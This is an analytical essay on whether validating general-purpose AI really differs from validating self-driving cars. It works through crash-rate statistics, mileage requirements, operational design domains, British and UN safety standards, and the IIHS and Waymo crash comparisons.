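# Is the contrast between validating self-driving cars and validating general-purpose AI overstated?

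## How is driving validated, and why is general-purpose AI said to be different?

Validation means gathering evidence that a system is fit for its use. For self-driving cars, one kind of evidence that has become prominent is their number of crashes per mile compared with that of human drivers. These cars run on an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving under stated conditions, with nobody supervising from the driver's seat. General-purpose AI, meaning a model or system that can do a wide range of distinct tasks, such as a large language model or a chatbot built on one, has no comparable figure. Several writers on AI safety infer that the two differ in kind, because driving is a single task with a countable harm, while general-purpose AI has no fixed task and no measurable harm rate. The strength of that inference depends partly on what crash rates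 establish about cars, which is less than people often suppose.

### Rates, exposure and benchmarks

A harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, the amount of use in which the harm could have happened. For driving, exposure is usually measured in miles. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, starts from official figures for 2013. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles that year and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. There were 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

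Dividing by exposure matters because a raw count rises with use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, points out that its number of collisions can grow with its mileage while its rate per mile falls. Counts of AI incidents have the same problem. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, list three things that a raw count mixes together: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely a system is used, and the harm rate, which is how often harm follows from a given amount of use.

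Crash studies must also compare the rate with a benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers crash in comparable conditions. Researchers can estimate it because driving has a reference population, people who already drive without the system and whose crashes the police record. Outcome-rate validation is the general name for judging safety by counting harmful events per unit of use and comparing the rate with a benchmark or a fixed limit.

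The benchmark changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives later values of 1.11 for 2019 and 1.34 for 2022.

### How many miles without a death?

Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet would have to drive, without killing anyone, to show that its death rate is no higher than the human one. Suppose that each mile carries the same small chance F of a death. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is then R = 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles without one is Rⁿ. If the fleet were exactly as deadly as human drivers, F would be 0.0000000109. The question becomes how long a run without deaths must be before a fleet that bad would have only a 5% chance of achieving it by luck:

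Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles.

Here, "95% confidence" means that a fleet no safer than human drivers would pass the test about one time in twenty. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. The required miles are roughly three divided by the death rate per mile, since ln(0.05) is close to −3. With the 2022 death rate, the requirement drops to about 224 million miles. A single death during the test raises the requirement based on the 2013 rate to about 435 million.

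Harder versions of the question take more driving. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, because the precision of a count improves only with its square root and (1.96 / 0.2)² is 96. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, if it is, takes about 11 billion miles, or five centuries for the same hundred cars. If the fleet is only 5% safer, it takes 215 billion miles.

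*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper published by the engineering society SAE, criticizes calculations like these for using the Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism has little effect on the numbers above. The 275 million figure comes from the binomial formula, which doesn't use the bell curve, and the billion-mile answers assume dozens of deaths, well above the thirty or so at which Kalra and Paddock consider the approximation acceptable. The criticism matters more for a young fleet with a handful of fatal crashes, the case for which the SAE paper offers a different method.

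Deaths are also the hardest outcome to use. Injuries are about seventy times as common, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would support the corresponding claim about injuries. Kalra and Paddock's worked examples assume that an ADS is 20% safer than people, but a larger improvement can be detected in fewer miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison that covered only 7.1 million Waymo miles and found an injury-crash rate 80% below the human benchmark.

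### Release and track record

The arithmetic does little to help a developer decide whether to launch a first driverless fleet, because a fleet can hardly collect that many miles before it is in service. In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock's warning that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. She and Kalra concluded that test driving alone could not supply the evidence, and recommended simulation, scenario tests, pilot studies and regulation that officials revise as results come in.

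Some safety engineers think this way of posing the problem is artificial. In a mailing-list thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one contributor objected that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if its mileage were the only thing known about it. The contributor argued that no company would build a self-driving car without "abundant precautions", so the better question is how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence, but still found the mileage calculations useful for exposing claims of great safety that rest on very little evidence.

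At the point of release, developers use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Waymo's safety case describes the system, the methods and metrics used to test it, and the results. Waymo explicitly distinguishes this from its published crash comparison. It says that a statistically significant reduction in crashes is a safety benefit, but that the claim that the system is "safe enough" is made in the safety case, before each release. This distinction deserves some weight because Waymo has a commercial reason to let readers treat its crash figures as proof of adequate safety.

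Crash rates show whether a system already in service has been safer than the human drivers it replaced. Indirectly, a good record also makes the process that approved those releases look more trustworthy for the next one, but the next software version starts with no miles of its own. Even for systems in service, there may be too little data to compare deaths. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, and it still reports too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths. That total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and it uses the national death rate.

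Validating self-driving cars for release is still an unsolved problem. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) surveyed research, standards and regulation and found that the assurance needed for AI in such safety-critical systems was "still not in place". One reason they give is that developers often fine-tune a pre-trained model for driving, which changes its behaviour enough to make earlier validation obsolete. They do not expect formal safety proofs for systems this complex, and they consider validation in real traffic indispensable.

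Like a self-driving car company, a chatbot's developer has to decide whether to release its product and could, in principle, look back later at what happened. Comparing Waymo's crash record with a chatbot's pre-release test scores therefore mixes evidence about what happened after release with evidence used to decide on release.

### The contrast in its strongest form

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), who work at universities and AI companies, make the most careful case for the difference in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. They acknowledge that people use many products, from personal computers to medicines, for purposes the makers never planned. But they argue that generative AI differs because its makers often deliberately leave its uses open-ended. Evaluators then struggle to define what to measure and fall back on vague targets such as "general intelligence".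 Evaluation is also difficult because the same input can produce different outputs, and because long social interactions with a chatbot may create risks that change over time.

Yet the same paper urges the field to learn from transport and medicine. The car industry first blamed drivers for crashes, and the response was licences and drink-driving laws. Attention later moved to "crashworthiness", how well the car itself protects people, and in Europe that idea eventually grew to cover pedestrians and cyclists. It took decades to settle on a measurement target that now looks obvious. The medical example is about harms that nobody could have specified in advance. A reporting database helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for boys and young men aged 12 to 17. On this account, much of the difficulty with generative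 AI comes from the field being young and may ease.

Others are less hopeful. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, wrote that without a defined operating envelope, evaluating the risk and safety of general models had become "intractable" because the models have so many applications and therefore so many risks. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, go further. They argue that developers of narrow AI decide what counts as correct when they define the task, so they can measure the error rate against labelled examples. They say no such standard exists for the argument, analysis and judgement that general-purpose AI produces. An answer can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead by what it leaves out. They cite an experiment in which AI-written code often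 passed its automated tests but was still unfit for use, and they conclude that nobody can vouch for the safety of such outputs without first having a way to tell whether they are good enough to use.

This argument is strong against accuracy scores but weaker against harm rates. The paper's examples of narrow AI are tools such as face matching and reoffending scores, which have right answers in a way that a drive across town does not. Crash statistics count injuries without defining correct driving, so the lack of a standard for correct conversation cannot by itself stop anyone from counting harms. The same paper also argues that the harms of general-purpose AI are open-ended, depend on context, and are themselves in dispute, and that objection does apply to harm rates. For example, people argue about whether a summary was biased but seldom about whether an airbag went off.

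Two other papers locate the difference in other obstacles to validation, which are real but also apply to driverless cars. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of 262 papers, deals with agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and use software tools with some independence. It concludes that tests of components and scores on standard task sets do not validate such a system, because what matters is a whole course of action over time. That is true, but a car journey is also a course of action over time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which engineers freeze after certification, with AI systems, which keep changing through retraining and new tool access. Waymo's software changes too, and its published record combines miles driven on many releases.

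Setting aside those shared obstacles, the strongest version of the contrast goes roughly as follows. A crash rate works for driving because people knew, before the first driverless mile, what would count as failure, what to divide by and whom to compare with. General-purpose AI lacks all of this because it is designed to be versatile. Testing it on one task gives evidence about that task, but the next user may ask for something else, so no amount of such testing adds up to a failure rate for the whole system.

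### Two objections and four possible differences

One objection is that driving is open-ended too. Kalra and Paddock wrote that engineers can test airbags under controlled conditions in a laboratory, but that autonomous vehicles need testing on public roads because of the "diversity and unpredictability" of what they meet there. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) lists road vehicles among the autonomous systems whose operating environment may be underspecified, or even unknown, when they are designed. Developers deal with this partly by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather and speeds for which they design the system, and Khlaaf proposed using ODDs for general models as well.

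The other objection is that most people and firms use general-purpose AI through products with an intended purpose, meaning the use that a developer or deployer declares, and that use may be narrow enough to test. Relins and Birks reject this in advance. In their view, every tool built on a general-purpose model inherits the model's troublesome properties, however specialised the tool looks.

Even if both objections succeed, validating general-purpose AI may still differ from validating self-driving cars for any of four reasons. A general-purpose system may perform such a wide range of tasks that no single rate describes it. Its harmful outcomes may leave no record that anyone can find, classify and count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomous vehicles as a rare case where mandatory reports and mileage supply a true incident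 rate. So many steps, human decisions and months may separate an AI system's output from an injury that nobody can tell how far the output contributed. Finally, there may be no reference population, because people may never have done the same thing without the system, or nobody recorded how often they came to harm.

It matters which of these differences explains the contrast, because they have different remedies. A reporting law could improve observability but would not address breadth. The obvious remedy for breadth is to restrict what the product does.

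The contrast is overstated if either of two things is true. First, the difference may be one of degree, so that evaluators can calculate harm rates for general-purpose AI from the same kinds of data as crash rates, with more labour and wider error bars. Second, the difference may be large but come from missing records, long causal chains or the lack of a human comparison. In that case, driving is easier to validate because of a century of traffic statistics rather than because the task is fixed. The contrast holds if breadth alone is enough to prevent validation, so that a harm rate would not show how safe a general-purpose system is even if evaluators had a record of every harm, a count of every conversation and a good human comparison.

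## Is driving really one fixed task?

Engineers find driving hard to specify as a task because cars meet situations that nobody listed in advance, other people react to what the car does, and traffic rules sometimes conflict. People who contrast self-driving cars with general-purpose AI usually treat driving as a settled task of getting from one place to another without hitting anything. But if driving is open-ended, then evaluators have already estimated a harm rate for an open-ended activity, and the lack of a fixed task can't by itself rule out estimating one for general-purpose AI.

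### What turns up on the road

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper by German academics and industry engineers, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) describe the road as an open context, meaning that developers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet. In their invented example, a car drives past a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The engineers' description of the street included pedestrians, parked vehicles and the road layout, but not the fact that a parked vehicle can hide someone. The car therefore keeps going at a speed from which it cannot stop in time. This omission could cause the same collision whether the software consisted of hand-written rules or a neural network. Nolte and colleagues conclude that many of the difficulties people blame on AI in automated driving come from the road.

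Waymo accepts the point about unforeseen situations. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, acknowledges that finding every edge case on the road is impossible. One of his examples is a police officer directing traffic by hand at the site of a collision. The car has to work out what the officer means, and the same gesture can mean different things in different scenes.

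Some people will also try to exploit the car. *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, an online forum thread, lists ways to do it: boxing the car in, throwing paint at its cameras, or posing as a road worker to steal its cargo. One participant passed on a story that drivers in Karachi waiting at a red light on an empty road will move off if a motorcycle pulls up alongside, for fear of a mugging. Another doubted that human drivers handle such cases especially well. These are anecdotes and guesses, with no data on frequency, but the Karachi story is a clear case of a traffic rule conflicting with the driver's safety. One participant suggested programming cars to follow the rules people actually follow instead of the written ones, which would require someone to decide which unwritten rules count.

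### Standards written as judgments

Lawmakers have also avoided defining good driving with a formula. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must publish a statement of safety principles, which officials will use to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The statement must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for British roads to be safer with them than without them.

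In June, the Department for Transport published a draft of ten principles for self-driving vehicles (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). Among other things, a vehicle should obey traffic law, keep control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and respond safely to the emergency services. None of the principles contains a number, and they can conflict. For example, a driver who edges past a red light to let an ambulance through helps the emergency services but breaks traffic law, and the draft does not rank the two principles.

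The department also reports that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged when it asked for evidence in 2025. Respondents, and members of the public in workshops, described behaviour such as smooth control and early reactions to hazards. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is developing a test for automated lane-keeping, instead links the phrase to a driver skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Britain sets its standard above average driving because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Most crash benchmarks compare self-driving cars with all human drivers, so they don't directly test whether a car meets that standard.

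The British standard isn't final. The department still has to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the result, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (October 2026) by the trade association techUK. techUK supports principles based on behaviour but wants officials to apply them flexibly and in context. The self-driving taxis that reached London's streets in September still carry safety drivers, according to the law firm Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

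International rules use nearly the same words. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's forum on vehicle standards had adopted the first global regulations for ADS, which require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver. The report said they would take effect in about a month. The legal process is slower for the regulation that covers vehicle approvals. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and it counts as adopted unless contracting parties stop it within six months of the treaty notice (United Nations, 2026). That fits the British department's expectation of early 2027.

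Under a January draft of the UN rules, manufacturers make a safety case and regulators set no single bright-line measure of performance, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In May, Britain proposed explanatory text for the rules that would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the "competent and careful" standard, either by modelling a reference driver or by assessing behaviours (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Two companies could then meet the same legal requirement by quite different methods.

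The British department's reasons for rejecting a numerical target count against the objection that driving is open-ended, although the preceding points seem to support it. People had suggested requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or performance that matches the safest share of them. The department replied that British fleets would be too small in the short to medium term to support statistically significant conclusions. Official records may not cover the full range of collisions, problems at some police forces have made local figures unreliable, and safety varies between types of road. Collision counts also arrive too late for an official who must decide on authorisation beforehand.

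These reasons concern the quantity, quality and timing of data. The department did not argue that collisions can't be defined, or that collisions on different journeys are too different to add together. It will monitor fleets after authorisation and report every year on whether they meet the Act's two aims. Officials rely on judgment before release largely because there is no track record yet.

### Does driving need general intelligence?

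Driving is so open-ended that some people have asked whether a car that could drive anywhere would need artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in all areas. A problem is called "AGI-complete" if only AGI could solve it.

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AGI cannot arrive before self-driving does, because an AI with all human abilities could drive a car. He took his timeline for self-driving from Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project, who expected driverless cars to spread onto the roads over 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI would take at least that long, and probably much longer, since he considered driving a very low bound on human intelligence.

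The argument depends on an ambiguous date. A reader pointed out that Urmson also expected small deployments within five years, so part of his 30 to 50 years was for spreading a working technology. Brooks answered that those early deployments would not be Level 5, the industry's term for a car that can drive on any road at any time. That is a fair reply, but it makes the forecast hard to check against today's driverless taxis, which operate only in limited areas.

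Brooks wrote that a self-driving car "does not need to have general human level intelligence". When a reader suggested that full autonomy would need something close to it, he said he was not so sure and might be too optimistic. He expected cars to drive themselves first in places that people had modified for them. He thought deployment was being delayed because good performance in the average case is weak evidence of good performance in edge cases.

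Others think driving is too narrow to need anything like AGI. In the forum thread, one participant argued that a car only makes the kinds of decisions that people make within a few seconds, which excludes most of what a general intelligence would do. They also recalled Elon Musk saying that Tesla's software had to become much more general than the company first expected. Waymo's record is evidence for the narrow view in the areas where its cars operate, since nobody claims that its software has human-level ability at everything, but it doesn't show what driving anywhere would require.

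This dispute matters less for validation than it seems to, because how hard a task is to do is separate from how hard it is to score. Winning at Go was very hard for computers, but anyone could count the wins. Even if only an AGI could drive everywhere, people could still count its crashes and divide them by the miles it drove. Writing passable condolence letters might take far less ability, but an AI's failures at it would be harder to count.

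### How developers narrow the task

The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) reproduces SAE's definition of an automated driving system (ADS) as one that can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) describes the January draft of the UN rules in similar terms, with the system performing all the "tactical and operational functions" needed to operate the vehicle. Operational functions include steering and braking, and tactical ones include deciding when to change lanes. Neither includes choosing the destination, so the system's job is the same whatever the purpose of the trip.

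Developers limit where and when the system drives. These limits are called its operational design domain (ODD). SAE's standard J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Level 4 means full automation inside an ODD, and only Level 5 has an unlimited domain. SAE's definition of an ODD covers geography, time of day, the environment, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. One of the draft British principles is that a vehicle should drive itself only within its designed limits and should have a strategy for when it may be about to leave them.

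Waymo narrows the task further with detailed maps. The maps give the car a street's permanent layout before it arrives, which leaves computing power for anything new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The company says that maps give its validation a head start, so it can offer driverless rides from the first trip. Some rivals think such maps are unnecessary.

Finally, people outside the car can deal with what the car can't. Brooks noted in 2019 that the planned services would mostly run where a confused vehicle could simply stop. Somebody then has to sort out the situation. Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* explains that, under the British Act, a licensed operator must oversee any journey on which no one in the vehicle could take over, and that this could involve control rooms, remote assistance and escalation procedures. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework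 For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* quotes the Act's definition of autonomous travel, under which equipment controls the vehicle and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate driving intervention". This seems to leave room for a person to answer a stopped car's request for advice. A driverless fleet's safety record may therefore partly reflect the work of its remote staff.

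Drawing the boundary of an ODD is hard. For *Setting AI in context* (2022), Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues interviewed 13 people about it, mostly at car-parts suppliers and car makers in Sweden, the United States, China and Japan. The interviewees accepted SAE's definition, but all of them said the industry had no standard format for an ODD. Most thought the definition incomplete, for instance because it leaves out the state of the car's own sensors. Phrases like "good weather conditions" had no agreed meaning. The interviewees considered it impossible to list every scenario in a domain, and they had no accepted test for whether a list was complete enough.

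The interviewees did not agree on where to start. One described starting with what the car should do and then looking for the conditions in which it would do it, while another started with a set of conditions and looked for uses that fit. Because of this uncertainty, developers tend to start with a very restricted operational design domain (ODD) and expand it in small steps. The study is small, and most of the interviewees worked on driver assistance and sensing, so it may not describe a company like Waymo that builds the whole system. But the problem of completeness is probably not limited to suppliers.

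A complete list would still not be enough. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that tests of machine-learning systems must also contain situations in the proportions in which they occur. He imagines software that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will report 94% accuracy, and one who reverses the numbers will report 86%. With dogs and cats in the ratio found in Germany, about three to four, accuracy is 90.7%, so neither tester has measured how the software would perform in use. Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the description of the ODD, though his detailed example is a train, whose surroundings are simpler than a city street.

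The International Transport Forum also warns that manufacturers may tune their systems to pass a known set of scenarios. It recommends that authorities keep updating the scenarios and choose some at random.

Measuring crashes in ordinary service avoids most of these problems. Situations occur on the road in their natural proportions, whether or not an engineer thought of them, and the crash count includes any crashes they cause. Unlike scenario tests before release, a crash rate therefore doesn't depend on a complete description of driving.

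### Large models in a narrow job

Waymo's software has come to resemble general-purpose AI in some ways. The company says that in the industry's early days, developers used a separate model for each function, such as detecting pedestrians or noticing when a light turned green. Waymo has since moved to a few foundation models, large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt. For unusual scenes such as the police officer's hand signals, it uses vision-language models, which process images and text together. It trained these with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. The vision-language models are too slow and too poor at judging space to control the car, so they only supply hints to the faster system that does.

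Waymo's cars carry a separate AI-based layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo chose this over a pure end-to-end design, in which one neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Thirumalai told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems and say these are capable of humanlike reasoning. Axios notes that the debate is not settled, and that Waymo gains commercially if regulators adopt its standards, because rivals would have to match its years of testing.

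Waymo's design shows that a developer can use a broadly capable model in a product with a narrow purpose. The checking layer is possible because engineers can define much of what makes a path dangerous in terms of distance, speed and traffic law, however the model produced the path. Because such a layer is possible, the breadth of the underlying model is a poor guide to how hard a product is to validate. This is relevant to chatbots too, although a chatbot's developer would have to find something equally definite to check.

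### Many situations, one purpose

Driving situations vary without limit, but what the user wants the system to get done varies very little. That purpose largely determines what counts as failure. One self-driving car might hit a pedestrian hidden by a parked van, and another might misread a police officer and hit a cyclist. Both injuries can be recorded even if nobody foresaw the situations, and both count toward the same rate of injuries per mile driven.

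A chatbot's uses are harder to combine into one failure rate. A wrong answer about a tax return may cost the user money, while a wrong answer about chest pain may delay treatment. An evaluator would have to decide how many tax errors equal a missed heart attack, and would also have to count a conversation about taxes and one about chest pain as equal amounts of use. The objection that driving is open-ended therefore refutes the claim that a harm rate requires a predictable task, but it doesn't show that one rate can cover many purposes.

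Even this answer to the objection has weak points, because the number of purposes a system has depends on how one describes them. "Answering questions" sounds like one purpose, and driving becomes several if commuting, parcel delivery and ambulance work each count separately. The crash rate works because the same few harms matter on all those journeys. Evaluators could try the same approach with chatbots by counting only deaths and serious injuries across every kind of conversation. That number would be meaningful, but it would leave out most of what people fear from a chatbot, including bad financial advice and biased summaries. Deaths and injuries cover a much larger share of the concern about cars, though not all of it. Nolte and colleagues mention mishandled encounters with emergency responders as a harm that a purely physical definition leaves out. A general-purpose robot would be a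 harder case than either, because its harms would be mainly physical but it would have a great many purposes.

A crash rate also depends on the variety of situations a fleet meets, since it is an average over that mix of roads, weather and traffic. The British department cites Waymo's results as encouraging but cautions that they come from one operator and from outside the UK. Under its draft principles, comparisons with human drivers should reflect similar places and circumstances. Waymo's figures therefore describe particular fleets in particular cities during a particular period. They do not give a failure rate for its software everywhere, so a fleet in London would need its own record.

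Critics of general-purpose AI often ask for a single failure rate covering every use of a system. No automated driving system has one either. Failure rates for automated driving exist only for domains where a system has driven enough miles to estimate them, and the comparable figure for a language model would be a rate for each kind of use.

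## What judgment calls does a crash-rate comparison contain?

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires decisions about which crashes to include, which human miles to use for comparison, and how to allow for crashes that people never report. Waymo says the comparison comes down to four counts, the crashes and the miles on each side, but dividing crashes by miles doesn't settle these choices. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), the validity of such a comparison also depends on geography, operating conditions, the operational design domain (ODD) and how researchers build the benchmark.

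If these choices could produce any result, a crash rate would be little more reliable than an opinion about a chatbot's safety, and the contrast between validating cars and validating general-purpose AI would shrink. One way to find out is to change the choices one at a time and see how much the result changes.

### What counts as a crash?

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Until June 2025 its order covered any physical contact, however slight. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and they often don't report those crashes either. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites an official estimate that over half of American crashes in 2019, and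 about a third of those with injuries, were never reported to the police.

Comparing all of a company's reported contacts with only the police-reported crashes of human drivers can reverse the result. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all Waymo employees, examined a rival study that put Waymo's crash rate at four times the human rate. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, they could reproduce that figure by comparing every contact Waymo reported in San Francisco, 16.5 per million miles, with the national rate of police-reported crashes, 4.1 per million. When they counted only Waymo crashes with a police report, over 7.1 million miles in three cities, Waymo's rate was 2.1 per million miles, 55% lower than the human rate of 4.68.

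Nobody has a dependable human rate for crashes with any amount of damage. Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's rate in San Francisco with two human estimates. The first scaled up police records to account for unreported crashes, which gave 10.5 crashes per million miles and made Waymo's rate 57% higher than the human one. The second came from ride-hail cars fitted with sensors, which gave 64.9 per million and made Waymo's rate 70% lower, though it probably included bumps against the kerb that caused no damage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used the crash reports of human Uber drivers in the city. Kusano and colleagues put its human rate at 15.5 per million, with Waymo 9% below. They concluded that it was uncertain whether Waymo's rate of minor crashes was higher or lower than the human rate.

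Trivial contacts are part of the problem. About half the Waymo crashes in that study changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph, and leaving them out turned the 57% excess in San Francisco into a 24% reduction.

Researchers can avoid most of this by counting only severe crashes, which human drivers are more likely to report, but that leaves fewer crashes to analyze. The preprint's 85% reduction in injury crashes, which became 80% in the journal version, was based on three Waymo crashes. Waymo's figures to June 2026 are based on about 180.

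The result also depends on how severe a crash must be to count. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its human benchmark, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* quotes the company's claim to be more than ten times safer than the average human driver, which fits the serious-injury figure. The any-injury figure would make it between five and six times safer.

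The comparison changes again if only deaths are counted. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley. Waymo cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles, so Waymo's rate was higher. But at the human rate, 127 million miles would produce about 1.6 deaths, so two deaths are weak evidence in either direction.

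Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or in which nothing touched it. Police databases don't count such cars as crashed vehicles, so this keeps the comparison consistent. Removing parked cars took the 2023 study's count in Phoenix and San Francisco from 72 to 62. However, the contact rule means that if a robotaxi stops abruptly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash doesn't count against the robotaxi. A human driver who does the same thing isn't counted either, and nobody can tell from these data whether robotaxis or human drivers do this more often.

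### The insurance institute's study

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published the most detailed independent attempt to deal with the reporting gap. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, involved a car that a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. They dropped two more because the descriptions were unusable, leaving 736 crashes across all companies.

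They read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. A crash that set off an airbag always qualified, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene generally didn't. Each decision needed the agreement of two of the three authors, and all three discussed the cases that remained in dispute. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They counted the 159 yes and maybe cases, 22% of the total, as police-reportable.

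This question removes both crashes too minor to legally require a report and those that people tend not to report anyway, so the researchers made no separate correction to the human figures.

Only Waymo published its mileage, so the researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Its cars had 89 of the 159 crashes, including 64 in 49.96 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, although it had only 14 such crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. Other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

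| City | IIHS, police-reportable crashes | IIHS, injury crashes | Waymo's own figures, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 v 4.63 (−76%) | 0.25 v 1.33 (−81%) | 0.56 v 1.95 (−71%) |
| San Francisco | 1.56 v 2.40 (−35%) | 0.31 v 1.27 (−76%) | 0.67 v 6.71 (−90%) |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 v 4.01 (−71%) | 0.39 v 1.73 (−77%) | 0.86 v 2.49 (−65%) |
| Austin | 3.60 v 3.48 (+4%) | 0 v 1.42 | 0.52 v 3.25 (−84%) |
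| All cities | 1.28 v 4.06 (−68%) | 0.28 v 1.49 (−81%) | 0.67 v 3.77 (−82%) |

*Crashes per million miles, Waymo against human drivers. The IIHS figures cover 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cover 271.3 million miles to June 2026, and its total includes Atlanta.*

The Austin result is based on two Waymo crashes in about half a million miles. The study gives the excess as 3% and IIHS's news release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives it as 4%, but the difference is only rounding.

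The result depends heavily on how the crash descriptions are read. Of the 736 crashes, 372 involved driverless Waymo cars. Counting all 372 as police-reportable would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 firm yes answers would give a rate 88% below it. The researchers judged that 17% of the 372 were police-reportable. For Waymo to match the human rate, the share would have to be 55%, or about 203 crashes.

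Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgments of which crashes would reach the police against signs of police involvement in the federal data. Such signs appeared in 68% of the yes cases, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes. The researchers take this as evidence that they coded consistently, which seems right, and that they probably overestimated how many crashes would reach the police, which is doubtful. Because there were so many noes, the percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 the researchers counted. But police may have attended some of these only because the car was a robotaxi, so the check doesn't show that the count is too low either.

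### A second reading of the same reports

*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, by Doyeon Jang, used the same federal reports but had a large language model read them. Jang applied two definitions of a reportable crash. The first is a minimum threshold that needs little interpretation, met by a suspected minor injury or worse, a towed vehicle or an airbag deployment. The second is a written version of the reasonable-person test, again with yes, maybe and no as the answers.

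The share of crashes that qualified ranged from 12% to 36%, depending on the definition. For the crashes IIHS had used, the share was about 27% under Jang's reasonable-person test, compared with IIHS's 22%. If Waymo's driverless crash count rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would be about 61% below the human rate instead of 68%.

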